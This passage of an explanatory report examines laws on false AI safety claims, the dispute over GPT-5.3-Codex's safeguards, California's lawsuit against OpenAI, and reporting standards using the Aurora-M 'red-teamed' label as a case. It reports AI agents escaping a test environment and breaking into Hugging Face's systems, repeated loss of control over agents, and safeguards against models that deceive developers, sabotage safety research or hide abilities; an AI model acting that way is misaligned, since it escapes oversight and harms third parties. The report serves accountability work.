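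A false statement about a company's own testing is more like Workado's claim than Rytr's tool. But Workado and IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's arguments, and neither case was about red-teaming. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first offence under section 5, but breaking a final order can bring penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate.

### Falsely claiming official approval in the EU

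The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats it as always unfair to claim that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product when it hasn't. An authority doesn't have to show that the claim influenced any buyer. "Approved by the UK AI Security Institute" would break this rule if the institute had only tested the model, as would a false claim of approval by a private evaluator such as METR.

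"Red-teamed according to the executive order" probably wouldn't count as a claim of government approval, because "according to" describes how the developer worked and the phrase doesn't name a body that approved the result. Some readers would still infer that the government had checked the model, and a regulator could argue that the phrase implies approval. That argument would be stronger for a label such as "Biden-Harris red teamed", the name the Aurora-M developers gave one of their models. Even that label, though, could refer to where a list of concerns came from.

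Article 6 of the directive, on misleading statements, fits the phrase better. It covers false or deceptive information about the "results and material features of tests or checks carried out on the product", and statements about direct or indirect approval. Under Article 6, an authority must also show that the claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Article 12 lets courts and authorities require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This resembles the American substantiation rule, except that the trader may not have to produce anything until somebody asks.

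Both provisions apply only to traders dealing with consumers. A volunteer group that gives a model to other programmers may not be selling anything or addressing consumers, so the directive might not apply, however misleading the label was. In the US, an FTC rule has prohibited businesses since April 2024 from materially misrepresenting that a government body endorses or sponsors them.

### What SB 53 covers

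California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

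The act contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements:

- No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make one about whether it has implemented, or complies with, its own published safety framework.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A false claim about red-teaming for biological weapons could break the first ban. The ban doesn't cover claims about racial bias or rude answers, though consumer law might still apply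 if they are false.

Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. If someone writing a launch post honestly repeats an engineer's loose use of "red-teamed", the statement is made in good faith, but a court might find it unreasonable for a company with $500 million in revenue not to have checked the claim.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model is subject to the first ban but not to the fine. The state might try to use its general unfair-competition law against such a company.

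Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

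The act also requires a large frontier developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information counts. The developer may redact the report to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

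Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has followed its framework. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general and have reasonable cause to believe it happened.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated "high" in any risk area the framework covers (Fortune, 2026).

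OpenAI was more cautious about the rating in the system card. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the "High" threshold, but was treating it as "High" and "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the allegedly missing safeguards as protection against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The framework ties the misalignment safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside OpenAI. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the "High" rating should have triggered these safeguards.

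OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intention in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are necessary only if high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that the model had not shown that ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

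Critics objected to both the interpretation and the evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose youth organisation co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

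That last admission is awkward for OpenAI. When it lacked definitive evidence about the model's cyber capability, it cautiously assumed the model was dangerous. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it relied on proxies and decided the extra safeguards weren't necessary. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as stronger proxy results on autonomy, but a reader would want to see them.

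SB 53 penalises a misleading statement and a failure to follow one's own framework separately, and Nolan's account raises both possibilities:

- **Misleading statement:** "Activating the associated safeguards" could give readers the impression that every safeguard was on. But OpenAI published its narrower interpretation in the same card, which makes it easier to argue that it acted in good faith.
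- **Breach of the framework:** The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a breach. The outcome would depend on what the framework required, and a court might be unwilling to let a company benefit from ambiguity in its own rule.

If OpenAI's interpretation was a material change to the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented the interpretation as a clarification, so the two sides would probably disagree about whether that duty applied.

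The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action specifically about GPT-5.3-Codex is known. The allegation remains unproven, but the lack of a public case doesn't mean officials accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

The argument resurfaced in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. The incident involved different models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed those safeguards. But it made the question harder to dismiss as a dispute about wording.

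### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office's press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. The state sued OpenAI on November 16.

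Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about safety claims. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

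The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute. It doesn't cite SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general, so the state can use it against misleading assurances about risks that fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

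California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Ten misleading statements would cost one defendant $25,000 if each statement was one violation, but the sum could be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on them.

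California says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK clarifies that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

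Other states have used consumer law against OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's attorney general sued the company and Altman. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act requires. The word "knowingly" means a prosecutor or regulator would have to prove what the company knew. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to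 $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Many summaries still describe the June 2025 version, so anyone citing the false-statement rule should take its wording from the amended act.

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request from a national authority, or from a body that certifies high-risk systems, faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

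Article 101 applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently give it incorrect information in response to its request. It has had this power since August 2026. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

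These fines don't apply to a launch post. A developer that exaggerated its red-teaming in public but answered the Commission's questions accurately would owe nothing under either provision for incorrect information. If it repeated the exaggeration in its answer, the fine could be much larger than SB 53's. An outsider who finds a mismatch can therefore suggest that a regulator request information from the developer.

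### Which law reaches which claim

| Law | Who it covers | False claims it reaches | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most US businesses, of any size | Misleading or unsupported claims that matter to buyers | Usually an order first; fines for breaking it |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with consumers | False approval; misleading claims about tests | Set largely by each member state |
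| California Unfair Competition Law | Businesses | Misleading claims in general | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic risk; for large developers, their own frameworks | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The largest developers | False statements under the amended act | $1 million, then $3 million |
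| EU AI Act, Articles 99 and 101 | Companies answering official requests | Incorrect information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1%; €15 million or 3% |

Small open-model projects fall outside most of these laws. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the revoked executive order, and Aurora-M was far below it. A small team that fine-tunes someone else's enormous open model is probably outside SB 53 too. The law counts the original training run towards the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

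California's legislators chose this deliberately. They wrote in the act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and more legislation might then be needed.

Proposals to extend the act have revived worries about cost. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to add a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, argues that such duties, if they eventually applied more widely, could protect established companies from smaller competitors. A rule against false statements costs a small project much less, because the project can comply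 by describing its work accurately.

Consumer law applies however much computing power was used to train a model, but it covers only commercial activity. The FTC generally has no authority over genuine non-profits, and volunteers who share a free model may not be engaged in business. But the law does cover a company that builds a paid product on the model and repeats the volunteers' safety claim to its customers. The FTC took action against Workado, for example, which sold a detector that ran on a model anyone could download. A business that copies "red-teamed" from an open model's card into its own advertising needs evidence for the claim, even if it had no part in training or testing the model.

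## Reporting rules that would prevent relabelling

### How often a reader can check a claim today

A business that traces a copied safety claim to the original document may not find evidence for it there. *From Claims to Compliance*, a study by Mahule presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sorted 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment by how well the evidence supported them. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. The study used a three-point scale aligned with the AI policy work of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The middle column below is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures.

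| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worst, but an unsubstantiated claim can still be true. Mahule was scoring documents, not models.

The study gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. That is nearly the standard margin of error for 412 independent claims, but these came from 92 documents, about four and a half per document. A developer that documents one claim well probably documents its others well too. If claims in the same document had a correlation of just 0.2, the design effect would be 1.7 and the range would widen to roughly 32–44%.

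The scoring is probably a bigger source of error. Deciding whether a claim is "well supported" takes judgement, and Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers agreed only moderately when making similar judgements about benchmark papers. The sample also mixes developers' own cards with reports from an outside benchmarking project, so the 38.1% figure doesn't measure how honest or careful developers are.

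In *From Claim to Check*, a second ICML study, Chaudhury applied a stricter test by asking whether a reader could validate a claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of 61 claims by 12 model creators passed (21%, Wilson interval 13% to 33%). Claims usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or readers had no access to the material needed to repeat it. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and neither study is large, but in both, a reader could fully check only a minority of claims.

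### Comparisons of developers

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine companies. Seven expert reviewers graded evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, in six categories, two of which are relevant to safety claims.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
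| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

No company got a higher grade for assessing risks than for sharing information. But the information-sharing grade covers more than test results. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A customer checking a red-teaming claim should look at the evidence behind the grade, which the institute publishes in an appendix.

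*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure more directly, on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall reflects stricter scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that the researchers revised the indicators for the first time since 2023, and they also added companies. The spread of scores is more informative than the average. Stanford University (2025) describes a top group scoring around 75, a middle group around 35 and a bottom group around 15, with IBM highest of the 13 companies.

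Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Outsiders need details of the training data to trace a dataset's origin, and compute figures to tell whether a rule with a compute threshold applies. The check on Aurora-M was possible because its developers had published both. Aurora-M also shows the limit of a disclosure index, because a developer can disclose a great deal and still mislabel it.

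### Datasheets

The datasheet is the reporting rule most relevant to relabelling. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 as a standard set of questions for anyone who releases a dataset. The questions cover the dataset's purpose and origin, what people have used it for, and which uses its makers advise against.

A datasheet lets anyone who reads it see that a dataset has been relabelled. The datasheet for Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts gave their original purpose, and the Aurora-M developers' dataset card named Anthropic as the main source. Together, the two documents show that most of Aurora-M's prompts predate the executive order.

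A datasheet records a training dataset's original purpose, but a customer who reads "red-teamed" in a model's launch post has no reason to open it. Teams that borrow the data also don't have to copy that purpose into their own datasheets, so it can disappear after two or three rounds of borrowing.

Hugging Face encourages dataset cards, so many open projects publish one, though the quality is up to them. Commercial developers rarely publish one for the private data they use in safety tuning, and model cards don't reliably provide the missing information. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that the cards it examined consistently covered the quality of training and evaluation data, but rarely explained measures for safety, security or privacy.

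### STREAM for chemical and biological tests

STREAM is a reporting standard that connects the test to the threat. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several would make relabelling difficult. For full marks, a developer has to report:

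- which ability the test measures, which kind of attacker it concerns, and why the test is a suitable measure
- who wrote the answer key or grading rules, and what part the developer played
- how many items the model faced and, if they came from a longer test, how the developer chose them
- any departure from the test designer's recommended method, with a reason
- which version of the model took the test, and how its abilities compare with those of the released version

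All of this must be in the model report itself. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information that a reader would have to find elsewhere. Under that rule, the caveats on the Aurora-M dataset card would have earned no credit until the developers repeated them in the paper.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example of how much a change of method can matter. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling and hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill.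 (OpenAI did state the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this wasn't concealment.)

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. The figures below are for each report's best-documented test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 | 20 |
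| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or set out concrete results that would have proved its conclusion wrong. STREAM came out after these reports, so their scores reflect ordinary practice. No developer is known to have adopted the standard since, but outsiders can use it to score any report.

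STREAM would expose a borrowed biology benchmark that a developer had passed off as its own or used for the wrong threat. It would have done little about Aurora-M, because the current version doesn't cover red-teaming exercises and only a handful of Aurora-M's 40 test prompts concerned chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues also limit STREAM to the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. That is reasonable, since readers could then see that the test was useless.

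### Evaluation Cards and NIST's draft guidance

Forms have a poor record of adoption because they give busy people more work. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, therefore built software that collects published results from existing databases and flags what is missing. It shows whether somebody could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether that score can be compared with others, but it gives no grades.

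The software also traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. In one example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. A result on part of a test can easily be reported as a result on the whole test, and this record lets readers see when that has happened.

Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of distinct scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls randomness. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. More than one organisation had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these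 the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

The 96.5% means that few outsiders could repeat a result exactly. It shouldn't be read as the share of misleading scores, because a missing temperature setting is a much smaller fault than a mislabelled dataset. Safety benchmarks did relatively well on independence, with developers alone reporting only 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

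Evaluation Cards would show when a developer had claimed more from a score than the benchmark measures. They wouldn't reveal the problem with Aurora-M's "red-teamed" label, because it is based on a training dataset rather than a benchmark score. The cards use "provenance" to mean who reported a result, not who wrote the prompts. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns that the cards don't certify a model as safe or compliant, and can't replace an audit. The tool is public and holds results from 30 organisations, and its makers are working on links with Hugging Face and government institutes.

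NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks advises the people running the tests on how to set an objective, choose and run a benchmark, and analyse and report the results. Writing down the objective first would make it harder for an evaluator to claim a different one afterwards. But the guidance is voluntary and covers only benchmarks, so a developer could follow all of it and still call its safety-tuning data a red-teaming dataset. The guidance's main known influence is on the International Network's guidance for outside evaluators.

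### The model report in the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of models with "systemic risk" who sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a model report before putting such a model on the market. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, describe their evaluations and safeguards, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

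The random samples would help most against relabelling, because a developer choosing its own examples would pick more convincing ones. An official who received five blunt requests from 2022 under the heading "cyberattack evaluation" could ask where they came from.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code helps customers less than it helps officials, because signatories send the full report to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code also doesn't cover small models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 50 times the estimate for Aurora-M.

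### Safety cases

All of these rules produce lists of facts, and a reader still has to work out whether the facts support the conclusion. A safety case sets out that reasoning, and engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous systems. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition from Bishop and Bloomfield, in which a safety case is written evidence that makes a sound and persuasive argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

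Khuu and colleagues found 74 claims in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and worked out 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. They then drew some of the arguments as diagrams with three layers. The simplest one reads, from the top:

1. **Conclusion:** GPT-5 is fair.
2. **Strategy:** measure the model's biases with a benchmark.
3. **Evidence:** its results on BBQ.

Drawn this way, the fairness argument looks thin. OpenAI hadn't defined fairness in the card, and the whole conclusion depends on one bias benchmark, BBQ, whose accuracy score tends to track reasoning ability. By contrast, 29 of the 74 claims concerned chemical and biological risk, though their support was uneven. The argument about biology had several separate supports, but the one about chemistry depended on a single threshold assessment and on the safeguards working. Safeguards made up half the evidence in this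 part of the case, so if they failed, much of the argument would fail too.

The requirements are the researchers' reconstruction, and OpenAI might have drawn the diagrams differently. That is a reason for developers to write their own.

The same exercise would have stopped the Aurora-M claim early. The top layer would be the claim, "Aurora-M meets the order's red-teaming requirements". The middle layer would be the strategy of testing the model under the government's guidelines, and the bottom layer would be the results. No guidelines existed, so the middle layer would be empty. A team could fill it with "train the model on prompts about the order's concerns", but anyone reading from bottom to top would see that training a model doesn't show that it has passed a test.

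A safety case can also mislead. The fairness diagram has no missing boxes, so a careless reviewer would pass it. Someone has to challenge each link, preferably someone the developer doesn't employ. Few companies publish a full safety case for a model, so most readers will have to reconstruct one, as Khuu and colleagues did.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Most release documents come too late to affect training, and models can now cause harm while a company is still training and testing them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But a safety case made partway through a run has to rely on an earlier checkpoint, and further training is meant to make the model more capable. The case would need to state how much further training it covers and which new test results would end permission to continue. If the company approves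 its own case, outsiders will still be relying on its judgement.

### A minimum record for compliance claims

None of these standards would reliably have caught a small, open project like Aurora-M, which made a claim about a rule. A short record attached to the claim could catch such a project. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions for any claim about an AI system: what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A compliance claim needs a fourth question, about whether the rule applies.

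Some entries below come from existing forms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, for example, proposes a safety card with spaces for the size of the test set, the date, whether people or a model graded the answers, and whether the developer repeated its safety tests after further training. But the card makes numerical safety results optional, and a developer shouldn't be able to claim it met a rule without reporting them.

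The last column shows what the Aurora-M developers could have written, with later events added.

| Entry | What to write | Aurora-M |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The passage that imposes the duty | Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (reporting); the developers quoted only definitions, from sections 3(d) and 3(k) |
| Application | Whether it covers this model, and why | Almost certainly not: about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, against a threshold of 10²⁶. No official red-teaming guidelines existed |
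| Original purpose of the data | Who made it, when and why | About 70% of prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, collected to train and attack Anthropic's models; most of the rest new |
| Changes | What the developer kept, removed or rewrote | Kept the first message of each conversation; replaced all answers, starting from GPT-4 drafts |
| Use | Training, testing or both | Training. A separate set of 40 prompts for testing |
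| Tested version | Exact checkpoint and safeguards | The tuned model and the version before tuning; file hashes for the developers to add |
| Sample and scoring | Number of independent prompts, rule, and count of each result | 40 English prompts, each translated into six languages; −2, 1 or 2 points per answer; number of harmful answers for the developers to add |
| Tester | Names or roles, and any stake in the result | Four of the paper's authors, one of whom had helped edit the training answers |
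| Gaps | Parts of the rule or harm with no test, or a weak one | No test of self-replication; about six English prompts per kind of harm; no outside red team |
| Expiry | The date or change that ends the claim | Any change to the weights; the order itself lapsed on January 20, 2025 |

The rule in the second row would have settled the matter before anyone looked at the data. If a rule doesn't apply, a developer can still follow it voluntarily and say so. The rule in the fifth row prevents relabelling most directly, because a developer has to choose between training and testing. A developer that used the same prompts for both has to say so, and readers will know to discount the result.

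The number of harmful answers is missing from the seventh row because the developers published combined scores. An empty cell like that shows readers which question to ask, so the record should appear beside the claim or one click away, not in a dataset card.

Developers would probably skip the expiry entry most often, since every evaluation report that Staufer and colleagues examined left it out. A sensible entry names the changes that would require a new test and adds a date as a backstop. A date alone isn't enough, because a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour at any time.

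### Rewriting the headline

The title of the first Aurora-M paper described the model as "Red-teamed according to the U.S. Executive Order". An accurate version takes hardly any more space:

> *Aurora-M: an open multilingual model, safety-tuned on concerns from the U.S. Executive Order*

"Safety-tuned" describes what the developers did with the dataset, and "concerns" describes what they took from the order. A launch post has room for a little more:

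> *We tuned Aurora-M on several thousand safety examples covering concerns in Executive Order 14110. About 70% of the prompts came from data Anthropic published in 2022. In our own small test, the tuned model was less harmful than the base model. The order's reporting duty almost certainly doesn't apply to Aurora-M, and the government has not yet issued red-teaming guidelines.*

This would have been true in early 2024. "Several thousand" avoids choosing between the paper's 5,000 pairs and the larger total on the dataset card. "Small" replaces the confidence interval, and readers can find the numbers in the record. The developers can no longer claim to be the first to meet a government standard, but they can still report everything they achieved, including the new prompts they wrote for the order.

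They could also have kept the word "red-teamed" by reporting the red-teaming separately from the training, for example, "We red-teamed the model with 40 prompts of our own." That arguably fits the order's definition, and readers can judge how much weight to give 40 prompts.

### Cost to small projects

A volunteer team has no compliance department, so each new form takes time away from building the model. Reuel and colleagues give good reasons to take this burden seriously, noting that developers haven't widely adopted documentation that people must fill in by hand and that such forms often duplicate work already put into model cards.

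The minimum record is smaller than most and applies only to developers that say they meet a rule. A team without time for its ten entries can drop the claim and lose nothing else. The Aurora-M developers already knew nearly everything in the table and had published most of it across four documents. Collecting it would probably have taken an afternoon. The slowest part would have been reading the order closely enough to find the duty, which anyone who claims to comply with a rule should have done anyway.

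Exempting small projects would also leave some users without information they need. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan, in which models with downloadable weights were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. On a test of hidden instructions, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Nvidia is a large company, but small teams often build on open models, and their customers may have no safety document to consult other than the team's own.

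### Secrecy about hazardous tests

A developer can't publish its test questions about nerve agents. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of an example while leaving enough to show how hard it is. If material is too sensitive to publish even in this form, the developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no marks under STREAM.

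Most of the minimum record isn't hazardous, including the number of a legal clause, the original purpose of a dataset and whether the developer used it for training. The Aurora-M developers had a sound reason to withhold their 40 prompts, but it didn't prevent them from publishing how many answers in each category were harmful.

The arrangement works less well for those who can't find an independent body to help. OpenAI or Google can get a government institute to look at its biology tests. A volunteer project probably can't, and the institute would be right to spend its time on more capable models. Such a project should list the withheld material under "gaps" and make weaker claims.

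### Box-ticking

The most serious worry is that developers would fill in the record and change nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes three ways data disclosure rules can fail: the required information may not serve the rule's purpose, the rule may not be enforced, or the disclosure may not affect what developers do or what the public understands.

The record was designed by working back from an actual mistake, which helps with the first problem. Specific questions also help. McCaslin and colleagues asked about details such as the question-writers' experience, instead of vague questions such as whether a report describes how the developers made the test. "Was this data used for training?" has a yes-or-no answer, whereas a page on the developer's "approach to safety" is open to many interpretations.

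Enforcement is harder. Buyers could reject compliance claims that come without a record, and a false entry would give regulators a specific statement to pursue under consumer law. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls on NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to set such a condition for the most capable models. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that McCaslin and colleagues regard as perhaps the most successful of its kind. A similar rule for smaller models would have applied to Aurora-M, whose developers published their paper at a conference. A reviewer with the record could have asked them to change the title and a sentence in the introduction.

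Relabelling can be an honest mistake, and a form that requires someone to write "training" beside the dataset can catch it. No form will stop someone who is determined to lie. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests that had far more detailed rules than any AI evaluation does.

The third problem is that most people will read the headline and never open the record. Publishing more information doesn't fix this, so a rule should bar the headline from claiming a test, a tester or a legal duty that the record doesn't contain. An editor can apply that rule in a few minutes without knowing any machine learning.
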